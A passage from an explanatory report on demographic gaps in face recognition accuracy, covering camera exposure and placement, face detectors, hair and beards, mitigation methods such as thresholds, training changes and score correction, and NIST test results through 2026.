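A camera's exposure setting determines how much light it collects. Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), in proportion to the light that reaches it. One person's skin reflects 50% of the light and another's reflects 10%. On each face, the brightness around the eyes, nose and cheekbones varies by up to a fifth above or below that face's average. With these invented figures, the camera records the two faces as follows.

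| Exposure | Lighter-skinned face | Darker-skinned face |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 51 to 77 | 10 to 15 |
| Normal | 102 to 153 | 20 to 31 |
| Double | 204 to 255, with the brighter half pure white | 41 to 61 |

At normal exposure, the camera records about 50 steps of brightness in the lighter face and about 10 in the darker one. If a bright window is behind them, an automatic camera may halve the exposure, which leaves about five steps for the darker face. Doubling the normal exposure would help the darker face but erase the shading from half of the lighter one. Real cameras brighten dark tones before saving a picture, but this also amplifies the sensor's random noise.

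NIST lists under-exposure of dark skin and over-exposure of fair skin as causes of missed matches. A badly exposed photo lacks details that appear in the person's passport portrait, so the two templates are less similar. FAS adds that dark skin may need a different type of lighting to bring out the structure of the face.

NIST's other example is a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people. If the camera is one metre away and 25 centimetres below a traveller's eyes, it photographs the face from about 14 degrees below. Grother's "capture envelope", the conditions in which face recognition should work, allows the head to tilt up or down by only 5 degrees. At one metre, a camera reaches that limit when it is about 9 centimetres above or below the eyes. Average height differs between men and women and between countries, so a badly placed camera can create an accuracy gap between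 demographic groups even if the algorithm treats everyone alike.

### One algorithm, eleven cameras

In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues measured how much the camera matters. Working for the US Department of Homeland Security at a test facility in Maryland, they studied 11 commercial camera systems. Each system photographed the same 363 volunteers, and the researchers used one leading algorithm to compare all the photos, so differences between the systems came from how they took the pictures.

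The researchers used photos taken at enrolment to estimate how much light each volunteer's skin reflected. Volunteers with darker skin tended to have lower similarity scores between photos of themselves, and slower transactions. Skin reflectance had a stronger effect than sex, age, height or glasses, and it predicted the results better than self-reported race. But the effect depended on the camera. It was smaller in the systems that were more accurate overall, and almost negligible in the most accurate one.

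This is good evidence that a better camera can remove most of the effect, though the sample of 11 systems is small. The study also measured similarity scores rather than missed matches, so it does not show how many more people with dark skin a real system would reject.

The same laboratory later repeated the analysis on a larger scale, testing 148 combinations of camera and algorithm with 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020 (Sirotin and Vemury, 2021). For each combination, the researchers started with eight characteristics, including eye colour and handedness, and kept only those that helped explain the scores. They kept skin lightness for 61% of the combinations and race for 6%, and they never kept race without skin lightness. Taller people tended to have lower scores.

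In a 2021 test at the facility, the median system correctly identified 97% of volunteers with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. It failed more than twice as often on the darker-skinned group. The best systems identified over 98% of every group.

*Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) found both over- and under-exposed photos from commercial systems. Scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as white, as one would expect if under-exposure were the main problem.

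Camera calibration may be partly responsible. Engineers calibrate a camera by photographing a chart of squares whose colours they know. The faces of more than 1,000 volunteers ranged from 23 to 66 on a lightness scale of 0 to 100, but the skin-coloured squares on one classic chart covered only 36 to 65. A camera could therefore reproduce those squares perfectly and still reproduce the darkest skin poorly.

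All these results concern comparisons between photos of the same person. Overall accuracy also depends on false matches between different people, which do not follow skin tone. The results are therefore compatible with *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), which describes an experiment suggesting that dark skin was not the main cause of lower accuracy for African-Americans.

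### When the software finds no face

The detector that finds the face in a photo can also fail more often for some groups. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two kiosks for processing travellers on 624 volunteers. One kiosk failed to get a usable photo of 2 people, and the other, which used an old face detector from OpenCV, failed with 44. Programmers download OpenCV, a free software library, more than half a million times a day.

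To check whether the detector was responsible, the researchers ran it on photos from the first kiosk. They also tried a detector from another free library, Dlib, and a newer one based on a neural network.

| Detector | Faces missed, kiosk photos | Faces missed, controlled portraits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (older method) | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Dlib | 4.0% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The researchers estimated that, other things being equal, the OpenCV detector would miss 24% of people with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.3% of those with the lightest. With Dlib, height mattered most, and the estimated failure rate rose from almost zero for the shortest person to 23% for the tallest. The 24% and 23% estimates are rough, with standard errors of 8 and 12 percentage points, because they describe people at the extremes of the sample.

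The controlled portraits showed the same volunteers facing the camera against a grey background, without glasses or hats. A developer who tested only on pictures like these would have found almost nothing wrong with either of the older detectors.

A prototype for TSA PreCheck, a US airport security programme, had a similar problem. Rice, writing for MeriTalk, reported that its face capture worked 88% to 97% of the time and was less successful for volunteers with darker skin. DHS was adding a manual option so that a failed capture would not have to delay the traveller.

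### Hair, make-up and beards

Women often have more missed matches than men, partly because their photos show less of the face. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used software to label every pixel as face, hair, clothing or background. In MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photos, women's faces more often filled 25% to 45% of the image, while men's more often filled 45% to 70%. Women's hair covered more of the ears and the sides of the face, and men's chins extended slightly lower in the image.

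The researchers then equalised how much of the face was visible. They masked the parts of every photo where fewer than 10% of the women's pictures showed any face, then paired each woman's photo with the man's photo whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. This gave 4,730 photos of each sex for white people and 12,383 for African-Americans. In these sets, women's rate of missed matches was the same as men's or slightly lower. In a third set, of Asian celebrities' photos from the internet, the gap narrowed but did not close.

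One of the algorithms was trained on a set with too few women, and the researchers did not retrain it. The gap in missed matches in the MORPH dataset therefore came mostly from the test photos. Balancing the photos for make-up as well further reduced missed matches for women.

The DHS tests also suggest that changes in appearance contribute to the gap between men's and women's scores. Men had higher scores than women in 46% of Sirotin and Vemury's models when the two photos came from different days. With photos from the same day, when hair and make-up would usually have stayed the same, this gap appeared less than half as often. The same-day comparison also used high-quality reference photos, which may partly explain the drop.

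Equalising how much of the face was visible did not remove the gap in false matches between women and men, and Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces are inherently more alike. Bhatta and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, later found that men's hairstyles could explain most of the gap. In the MORPH dataset, 90% of the photos of African-American men and 70% of those of white men showed facial hair. When the researchers removed photos of bald or bearded people and balanced the rest for how much hair covered the face, the gap largely disappeared for both false matches and false non-matches. This held for both racial groups and for two algorithms.

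Excluding bearded men meant discarding most of the men's photos, including many of clean-shaven men. In a check of 100 photos of clean-shaven African-American men, the software wrongly detected facial hair in 68. It rarely missed real facial hair, so the remaining photos were suitable for the comparison, but they were a small and unusual selection.

Beards help to tell men apart, so removing them narrows the gap between men's and women's false match rates partly by making men easier to confuse. This does not give a system's owner a way to reduce women's false matches. Beards also have a drawback for men, because a man who shaves his off will look less like his earlier photo.

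### When bad photos make strangers match

A poor photo can raise the similarity score between two different people's faces. In "Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?", a talk in June 2026, Grother gave the example of a face only 32 by 24 pixels that received a high score when compared with a stranger's.

A likely reason is that such a small image contains too little information to tell people apart. The algorithms that Bhatta and colleagues used resize every face to 112 by 112 pixels. A 32-by-24 image has only 768 pixels, so the software would have to stretch each one over about 16 pixels in the larger image. The resulting blur is unlike the faces in most training sets, and the network may produce similar templates for many such blurs. Grother advises keeping these abnormal images out of the network.

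His slides also show both error rates rising as the head turns to the side. Missed matches increase because a side view hides features visible in a frontal portrait. False matches may increase because the network counts an unusual pose shared by two faces as a similarity between them.

Bad exposure could also cause both false matches and missed matches. FAS warns that a low-quality photo in the gallery may match an equally low-quality probe of somebody else. If two strangers' faces are both nearly black, or both washed out, the photos have lost much of the detail that would distinguish them. A dark photo and a bright photo of the same person would probably look less alike. Lighting that regularly under-exposes dark skin might therefore increase false matches among dark-skinned people as well as missed matches, though it is unclear by how much. Police often search with stills from surveillance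 cameras, which can be small, dark and taken from a bad angle all at once.

Recent algorithms can still find the right person from some very poor photos. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with later and earlier pictures, using ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed him in full profile, in shadow, or with his head tilted by 55 degrees. Some other photos failed, including one where only one algorithm found him and ranked the portrait 15th. Every search photo was of the same man, so the demonstration cannot show whether accuracy differs between groups. It also did not measure how often the algorithms would mistake a stranger for him.

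### What better photography can fix

Uniform lighting, exposure set for the face rather than the whole scene, and a camera that moves up and down can remove much of the gap in missed matches. Staff can also ask people to take off their glasses, since glasses affected 96% of the models in a DHS study, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain*. The potential gain is large. FAS reports that the best algorithm for mugshots missed about one correct match in 500 on those photos, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photos with a gallery of visa photos.

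Photographers have less control over hair, beards and make-up, which people change between photos. A photographer can ask someone to move hair away from their face, but cannot make their current appearance match an old picture.

Most of the gap in false matches would remain with better photographs, since it appears even in NIST's tests on high-quality frontal portraits. In slides for a conference on travel documents, Grother (2024) wrote that "photography matters", but listed false positives across demographic groups as a problem that many developers had not solved. A shop or police force that installs better cameras should therefore expect fewer missed matches among dark-skinned people. Its false matches will fall mainly where the old images were very small, badly lit or taken from the side.

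## Methods for narrowing the gap

Narrowing the gap in false matches means changing the threshold, retraining the network or correcting the scores. An operator can usually change only the threshold. Retraining requires the developer, and correcting the scores requires access to the raw scores and sometimes the templates.

### Setting the threshold for the worst-off group

NIST advises operators to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate. In a 2019 example from Grother and colleagues, a system's owner wants no more than one false match in 5,000 and sets the threshold using one group. An audit later finds that a second group has five times that rate. The owner can raise the threshold until the second group meets the target, but the system will then miss more genuine matches in both groups.

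To illustrate the size of the tradeoff, suppose that photos of two different people receive an average similarity score of 0.20 in the first group and 0.245 in the second, while two photos of the same person average 0.80 in both groups. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| | Threshold 0.554 | Threshold 0.599 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, first group | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
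| False matches, second group | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Missed matches, both groups | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Both groups now meet the target, but the system rejects about three times as many legitimate users. The ratio between the two groups' false match rates has also grown, from five to six. So the remedy limits the risk to the worst-off group without making the groups more equal.

Closing a wider gap means rejecting many more legitimate users. If the second group's rate had been 100 times the target, the threshold would have to rise to about 0.70, and the system would reject 17% of them. An algorithm that better distinguishes images of the same person from images of different people would reject fewer.

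Grother and colleagues write that a system's owner might tolerate a high false match rate in a group that rarely uses the system, such as elderly people at a nightclub. This is easier to accept when the system controls entry than when it checks faces against a watchlist, where a false match can get an innocent person detained. Raising the threshold is not an option in investigation mode, which doesn't use one.

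### A separate threshold for each group

In the example, the owner could instead use a threshold of 0.554 for the first group and 0.599 for the second. Both groups would meet the target, and the first would keep its low rate of missed matches. The second group's rate would be three times as high, so a gap in missed matches would replace the gap in false matches.

The system would also need each person's demographic group. Grother and colleagues considered storing the traveller's sex, age and region in the passport so that a gate could look up the right threshold. This would work for honest travellers, but the researchers expected a black market in stolen passports from countries known to have low thresholds. An impostor would still have to resemble the photo, which limits the choice of passports. The operator would have to run tests to find each group's threshold and then keep demographic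 data on every user. Without a document, software would have to estimate the group from the face, and an error would lead to the wrong threshold.

The law may also limit the use of different thresholds for different groups. A border agency that used a stricter threshold for one race would be classifying travellers by race, which US courts allow governments to do only in narrow circumstances. EU data protection law restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin.

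Researchers still compare other methods against group thresholds. Brown and Russell (2026) applied these thresholds to AdaFace, an openly available network, in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*. On the Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) test set, at an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, group thresholds raised the share of genuine pairs matched from 70.8% to 74.1%. But the network became no better at telling people apart within any group, because moving a threshold does not change the order of the scores.

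### More varied training faces

For the longer term, Grother and colleagues suggested that developers try training on photos from more parts of the world. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, a University of Zurich team compared the balanced training set BUPT-Balancedface with a larger, unbalanced one.

The team measured how unequal the error rates were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. They tested on RFW and on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which has 800 people in eight groups defined by race and sex.

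| Training set | False matches, RFW | False matches, BFW | Missed matches, RFW | Missed matches, BFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Balanced | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

With balanced training, false matches were spread much more evenly across demographic groups on the BFW benchmark but no more evenly on RFW, and missed matches were spread less evenly on both. The training sets also differed in size, so balance may not be the only cause.

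The false match coefficients appear to be calculated from very few errors. The published values change in fixed steps, and the step size is consistent with a total of about 11 false matches on RFW and 27 on BFW. On RFW, moving a single false match to a different group can change the coefficient by 0.06 or more.

Equal numbers per group may also be the wrong way to balance a training set. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, used software to rate how strongly each face showed the traits of its labelled group. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-rated person from whichever group had the lowest average rating, until they had dropped between 3.5% and 50% of the people. Networks trained on the remaining faces were fairer and more accurate than networks trained on sets of similar size with equal numbers per group. However, the method depends on the rating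 software, and networks trained without "untypical" faces might work poorly for people of mixed ancestry.

Developers can also train networks on generated faces, which avoids using photos of people without their consent. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), most synthetic training sets have produced networks that are less accurate on RFW than those trained on real photos, for every ethnic group. The best synthetic set, VariFace, led to 95.9% accuracy on white faces, 93.6% on African, 93.3% on Indian and 91.8% on Asian ones. It outperformed one well-known set of real photos but is not publicly available.

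Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, generated 500,000 images of about 10,000 invented people, spread evenly over age, race and sex. They trained a network on these images and divided the worst-off racial group's miss rate by the overall miss rate. The ratio averaged 1.10 over five tests, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for networks trained on two other synthetic sets. But the network with the 1.53 ratio was smaller. The new network was also less accurate overall, so its more even errors may not have left any group better off. The ratio also covers only missed matches, which vary less between groups than false matches do.

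Faces made by image generators also lack variety. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute had to discard 70% of one generator's West African faces as near-duplicates, but only 26% of its Northern European ones. Karpukhin and colleagues also found too many lookalikes in groups that were rare in their generator's training data.

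Higher accuracy does not narrow the gap by itself. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that networks trained on synthetic low-resolution images became more accurate, but the differences in false match rates between groups did not shrink consistently. In every reported test on the Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) dataset, African faces had the highest false match rate and white faces the lowest.

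### Changing what training rewards

A developer who can't collect more photos of a small group can make each one count for more. In the Zurich team's version, the weight for a group is:

weight = N ÷ (D × n)

Here N is the number of training photos, D the number of groups and n the number of photos of that group. With four groups, photos from a group that makes up 70% of the set get a weight of 0.36, and those from a group that makes up 10% get 2.5. The team used these weights together with another change to the training, so their results do not isolate the effect of the weights.

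Other methods alter the loss function, another name for the cost function. A common one, ArcFace, gives each person in the training set a centre in the template space. For one photo, the loss is:

Loss = −log [A ÷ (A + B)]

A = e^(s × cos(θ + m))

B = the sum of e^(s × cos θⱼ) over every other person j

θ is the angle between the photo's template and its own person's centre, and θⱼ is the angle to another person's centre. The constant s, usually 64, controls how sharply the loss reacts. The *margin* m makes the photo seem further from its own centre than it is, so the network has to pull each person's photos closer together than it otherwise would.

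ArcFace uses the same margin for everybody, typically 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The simplest group-based version replaces m with a separate value for each group g:

A = e^(s × cos(θ + m_g))

Suppose a photo lies 40 degrees from the centre for the person it shows and 60 degrees from the only other person's centre. A margin of 0.3 radians raises the 40 degrees to 57 when the loss is calculated. That is still less than 60, so the loss is only 0.07. A margin of 0.5 radians raises the angle to 69 degrees, and the loss is 8.7. The network therefore keeps adjusting with the wider margin but almost stops with the narrower one. A developer could use the wider margin for groups whose templates are crowded together.

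The Zurich team tested RamFace, a published method that adjusts margins by group, and its own method, DeSCon-Hard. ArcFace compares each photo with people's centres, but a working system compares photos with each other. DeSCon-Hard therefore adds a second loss. For each photo, it finds the ten most similar photos of other people from the same demographic group in the current training batch and pushes their templates away from that photo's template, because these pairs are the most likely to cause false matches. The table gives the Gini coefficients for false matches after training on the balanced set.

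| Method | RFW, smaller network | RFW, larger network | BFW, smaller network | BFW, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| RamFace | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeSCon-Hard | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

RamFace made false matches more uneven across demographic groups in three of the four cases. It did better after training on unbalanced data, but in that case the share of genuine pairs it recognized on RFW fell from 78.5% to 71.8%. The team had to rebuild RamFace from its published description, so their version may perform worse than the original.

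DeSCon-Hard improved every figure, but the smaller network's changes are so small that one or two false matches could account for them. The larger network's improvement on BFW is more convincing: the share of genuine pairs it found rose from 78.0% to 79.9%. The method adds less than 1% to training time and no computation when the system is in use. It needs ethnicity labels for the training photos, and the largest collections don't have them.

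The team set each network's threshold to give the same overall false match rate. On test sets with groups of equal size, a lower coefficient therefore means that about the same number of false matches was spread more evenly, with more of them in the groups that had previously had the fewest. The team did not publish the rates for each group, so the paper does not show which groups gained or by how much.

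Another method, MixFairFace, mixes features from different faces during training. It made the rate of missed matches more even across groups on RFW, but accuracy fell sharply on IJB-C, a large general benchmark. There, the smaller network correctly matched 73% of genuine pairs with MixFairFace, compared with 91% without it.

### Correcting scores after training

A system can also adjust its scores without retraining. One technique compares each probe with a fixed set of strangers, called a *cohort*, and uses the results to correct for faces that resemble everyone:

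corrected score = (score − cohort average) ÷ cohort standard deviation

Suppose two probes each score 0.60 against somebody in the gallery. The first averages 0.30 against the cohort and the second 0.42, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives corrected scores of 6.0 and 3.6, so a threshold of 5 accepts only the first. The correction doesn't require knowing anybody's demographic group. It also works for one-to-one comparisons, unlike the gallery-based adjustments in some search algorithms.

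Geradts based the correction on each probe's 100 highest scores against a cohort of 600 synthetic faces of mixed origin. He tested seven open-source networks on real faces degraded to look like CCTV stills. The highest false match rate of any group was 3.2 to 3.9 times the lowest before the correction, and 1.8 to 2.3 times the lowest afterwards. On synthetic video, the correction also cut missed matches from 53% to 30%, so the narrower gap there did not come from making the system less accurate.

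The same correction did harm in another test. Forensic laboratories convert scores into *likelihood ratios*, which measure how much more probable a score is if both images show the same person than if they show different people. On real surveillance images, 4% to 7% of stranger pairs got a ratio above 1 with this correction, which wrongly favours a match, compared with 0.5% with a correction based on the whole cohort.

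Other researchers adjust similarity scores separately for each group. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) reports that this can make scores for photos of different people more even across groups, but makes scores for photos of the same person less even. This happens for the same reason as with group thresholds, since lowering all of a group's scores has the same effect as raising its threshold.

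To avoid using demographic labels, some methods sort templates into clusters of similar faces and correct each cluster separately. Brown and Russell instead trained a small model to estimate the probability of a match from the similarity score and the midpoint between the two templates. The model can learn that a score of 0.60 is weaker evidence of a match in a crowded part of the template space. One version also takes a measure of this crowding as input.

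The table shows, for the worst-off group, the chance that two random images of the same person score higher than two random images of different people. This is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing. FairCal is an earlier method that uses clusters.

| Test set and network | Before | FairCal | Brown and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, ArcFace | 0.963 | 0.967 | 0.974 |
| RFW, MagFace | 0.941 | 0.945 | 0.959 |
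| BFW, ArcFace | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| BFW, MagFace | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.949 |

Brown and Russell also checked for *levelling down*, in which a method narrows a gap by making the best-off groups worse. On RFW, their method improved all four groups with every network they tested. On BFW, the worst-off of the eight groups improved each time, but the first group that did not improve ranked between second and fourth from the bottom.

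The measure covers all possible thresholds, so it can rise even when a system gets worse at the strict threshold it uses. With MagFace on RFW, the share of genuine pairs correctly matched at an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000 fell from 49.6% to 46.6%.

The gains may also depend on a weak starting point. In a follow-up on RFW with stronger ArcFace templates, the worst-off group's figure rose only from 0.990 to 0.991. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, aligning the faces properly raised ArcFace's accuracy from about 82% to 98.8%, and the correction then made almost no difference. Developers should therefore fix the basic processing first.

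### Adding more detail than the face provides

Grother and colleagues also suggested looking for features that separate even close lookalikes. A patented method from 2004 can distinguish identical twins by their skin texture, but it needs much sharper images than most systems collect.

Systems can also check irises, which differ even between twins and which some cameras can photograph along with faces. If a system accepts a person only when both match, false matches become very rare for every group, but missed matches become more common. If each check independently rejects 1% of legitimate users, the two together reject about 2%. Irises are also hard to photograph from a distance, which limits their use in surveillance.

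### What has worked in commercial products

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies of training or score correction measured the gap between groups on real faces before and after changing a commercial product. Geradts's test on surveillance images came closest, using scores from a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. But the 130 people in the test, most of them Croatian, were too few and too similar to show whether the correction narrowed the gap.

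The best commercial evidence that the gap can be narrowed still comes from NIST's 2019 study, in which search algorithms from Idemia and a few other companies had stable false positive rates across demographic groups. Those algorithms were prototypes, and NIST did not test them with and without each remedy. In December 2025, NIST reported that some developers had since addressed the differences between groups in their algorithms' error rates, but it did not say which methods they had used.

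## How the gaps have changed in NIST's tests since 2019

Since 2019, NIST has continued to test the algorithms developers send it, now under the name Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. The best algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than in 2020. Most of them still have much higher false match rates for some groups than others, though a few companies have narrowed that gap.

### Four ways to measure a gap

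Suppose an algorithm makes 1, 2, 4 and 32 false matches per 100,000 pairs of strangers in four groups. A tester can express the inequality in several ways:

- The absolute difference is the worst rate minus the best: 32 − 1 = 31 per 100,000.
- The worst-to-best ratio is 32 ÷ 1 = 32.
- The worst rate can also be divided by the *geometric mean*. For four groups, this is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together: 1 × 2 × 4 × 32 = 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The result is 32 ÷ 4 = 8.
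- The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two groups, divided by twice the average rate. The six possible pairs of groups differ by 15.8 on average and the average rate is 9.75, so the coefficient is 15.8 ÷ 19.5 = 0.81.

The table adds two possible later versions of the same algorithm.

| | First version | Every rate halved | Best group improves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 | 1, 2, 4, 32 | 0.5, 1, 2, 16 | 0.1, 1, 2, 16 |
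| Absolute difference | 31 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 32 | 32 | 160 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Halving every rate makes every group better off, but the absolute difference is the only measure that changes. Every group is also better off in the last column, yet the worst-to-best ratio is five times as high because it uses only two groups' rates, and one of those groups improved tenfold. The last two measures use all four rates and change much less.

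Which measure matters depends on how the system is used. FAS gives the example of a system that errs once in a billion queries for one population and twice in a billion for another, where a ratio of two hardly matters. But FAS warns that a more accurate system may be used much more widely and so produce more errors in total. Ratios measured on good photos may also predict the ratios on bad ones, where errors are common.

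Researchers settled on the last two measures only recently. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) applied two earlier measures, one from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and one from NIST, to real error rates, and proposed a version of the Gini coefficient instead. In July 2022 NIST published a draft report, NISTIR 8429, which mostly compares the strengths and weaknesses of such statistics, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Grother (2022), in *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, described these statistics as a target for designers to optimise. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then included both the worst rate over the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient in their standard 19795-10 (ISO/IEC, 2024).

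If a group has no errors at all, the geometric mean is zero, so the worst rate can't be divided by that mean. Howard (2022) listed how to handle this case as an open question. The Gini coefficient has this problem only if every rate is zero.

### Fewer missed matches

According to FAS, the lowest miss rate in one of NIST's one-to-one tests fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. In January 2025 the best algorithm missed 0.13% of pairs showing the same person, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, the lowest miss rate fell by a factor of five over the same period, to 0.05%, with false alarms in 0.3% of searches for people who were not among the mugshots.

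Progress looks slower at a stricter threshold. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* recorded that in August 2020 the best algorithms in the visa and mugshot tests missed 0.25% to 0.35% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. By the end of March 2026, the best figure for mugshots was about 0.2%. According to FAS, error rates have halved every two years over the long run, a pace that would have cut the 2020 figure to about a seventh. The leading algorithms may have few easy errors left to eliminate in the mugshot test. In June 2026, Grother listed the remaining problems as very poor photos, ageing over many years, children and injuries.

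IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its new algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 one when searching for travellers in NIST's visa and border photos. The company also said it was in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives, but gave no figure to support this.

These are the best results, and customers may be using much less accurate algorithms. NIST's one-to-one rankings include more than 350 algorithms. An Iris ID algorithm ranked a little above the middle missed 1.08% of pairs of border photos of the same person at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Grother also warns about organisations that keep running old algorithms, and advises them to write regular updates into their contracts.

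Missed matches still vary with age. In a test reported in Grother's slides, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI compared photos of the same people taken ten years apart. It missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys whose first photo was taken in their early teens. Adults aged 30 to 60 were the easiest to recognise. Except in the teenage years, men were easier to recognise than women.

### False matches between two photos

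A drop in missed matches does not by itself narrow the gap in false matches. As of June 2026, the latest figures for that gap are in a table that NIST last updated on 5 March 2025. The table covers 50 groups, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison uses high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age band and region of birth.

FAS reports that the most accurate algorithm in the table falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for East European men aged 35 to 50. The rate was about one in 50 for the women and about one in 15,000 for the men.

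That figure compares two extremes. FAS also averaged the broader ratios for the ten most accurate algorithms:

| Comparison | Ratio of false match rates, top-ten average |
|---|---|
| West Africans to East Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| Over 65 to ages 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

If the three effects simply multiply, an elderly West African woman would have about 307 times (23 × 4.6 × 2.9) the false match rate of a young East European man. That is close to 358, so the three smaller gaps combined would roughly account for the extreme figure.

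The most accurate algorithm in 2025 had 17 times as many false matches for West Africans as for East Europeans. In 2019, the Imperial College algorithm had about 16 times as many for Nigerian men aged 35 to 50 as for Polish men, and 15 times as many for Nigerian women as for Polish women. The comparison is rough because the countries and age bands are not identical, but there is no sign that the regional gap has closed among the leading algorithms. Yitu's 2019 algorithm had a ratio of less than four for the same two groups of men, lower than the 2025 leader's.

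The 358 comes from comparing the best and worst of 50 narrow groups, while the "10 to 100 times" that people quote from NIST's 2019 study comes from comparing whole regions. Comparing narrow groups this way will nearly always give a bigger number, so the two figures are not evidence that the gap has tripled.

The table's notes probably contain an error. They label the African column as the ratio of East Africa to East Europe, but FAS gives the same ratio for West Africa. The difference matters because NIST listed the two regions separately in 2019, and Somalis, who are from East Africa, had by far the highest rates. West Africa is more likely to be right because it is the African region in NIST's search tests and FAS reports that the worst-off group was West African. If the table included Somalis, one would expect that group to be East African.

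NIST describes the threshold as giving 3 false matches per 100,000 "overall", but the rate for East European men was already about 7. In 2019 NIST set such thresholds using mugshots and then applied them to application portraits, and it may have done the same here. If so, "overall" does not mean the average of the 50 groups, and a customer who relied on the stated rate would get more false matches than expected in every group that FAS mentions.

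FAS found similar levels of bias in later data on somewhat different tasks. In his June 2026 talk, Grother used a March 2023 algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics as an example. It falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 once in 72 comparisons, about 220 times the rate for Polish men aged 20 to 35, which was once in 16,000.

### False alarms in searches

NIST's separate table for one-to-many searches covers men and women from four regions (East Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia) and does not break results down by age. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the gallery produce a false alarm. It then applies that threshold to the other seven groups.

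The gaps vary widely between algorithms. For one algorithm in NIST's December 2025 slides, no group had more than three times the false alarm rate of East European women, or false alarms in more than 0.6% of searches. The 19-fold gap for West African women and the 200-fold gap for East Asian women described earlier come from two other algorithms in the same slides, and correspond to false alarms in nearly 4% and about 40% of searches. A buyer could not judge the size of these gaps from knowing only that an algorithm had "passed a NIST test".

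To allow for the unbalanced gallery, NIST also calculates an *implied false match rate* for single comparisons:

implied false match rate = FPIR ÷ number of people from that group in the gallery

The implied rate for East European women is 0.002 ÷ 27,994, or about 7 in 100 million. With one algorithm NIST highlights, the implied rate for West African women was about 4 times the rate for East European women. With another, it was 60 times the rate for East European women and 125 times the rate for East European men.

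The adjustment can also show a gap between groups that have equal false alarm rates. The gallery has 2.6 times as many East European women as West African women, so an algorithm with the same false alarm rate for both would have an implied false match rate 2.6 times as high for the West African women. That difference could appear in searches of a gallery with more West Africans. Like the search formula it comes from, the adjustment is unreliable for algorithms that do not compare the probe separately with each person in the gallery.

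Part of NIST's explanation of the implied rates is wrong, and a buyer who followed it would choose the worst algorithm in the table. The table gives each rate as a negative logarithm, so a value of 5 means 1 in 100,000, a value of 7 means 1 in 10 million, and higher values are better. But on the slide, NIST describes high values as "inferior" and adds that values above 7.2, the figure for East European women, indicate a higher false match rate. It then contradicts both statements by correctly stating that a value of 5.2 means a rate 100 times higher.

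When Grother showed the search results again in June 2026, he noted a 44-fold difference between groups. For one algorithm, he gave a false alarm rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. The women's rate was about 80 times as high, but the gallery had 5.5 times as many East Asian women as East European men. Adjusted for that, the gap in the underlying rate would be about 15-fold.

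Grother's 2022 slides compare false alarm rates by age and sex for a Canon algorithm from October 2021. He set the threshold so that 0.1% of searches for men aged 30 to 45 gave a false alarm. At that threshold, the rate was 0.9% for women of the same age and around 3% for teenage girls.

### Which companies narrowed the gap

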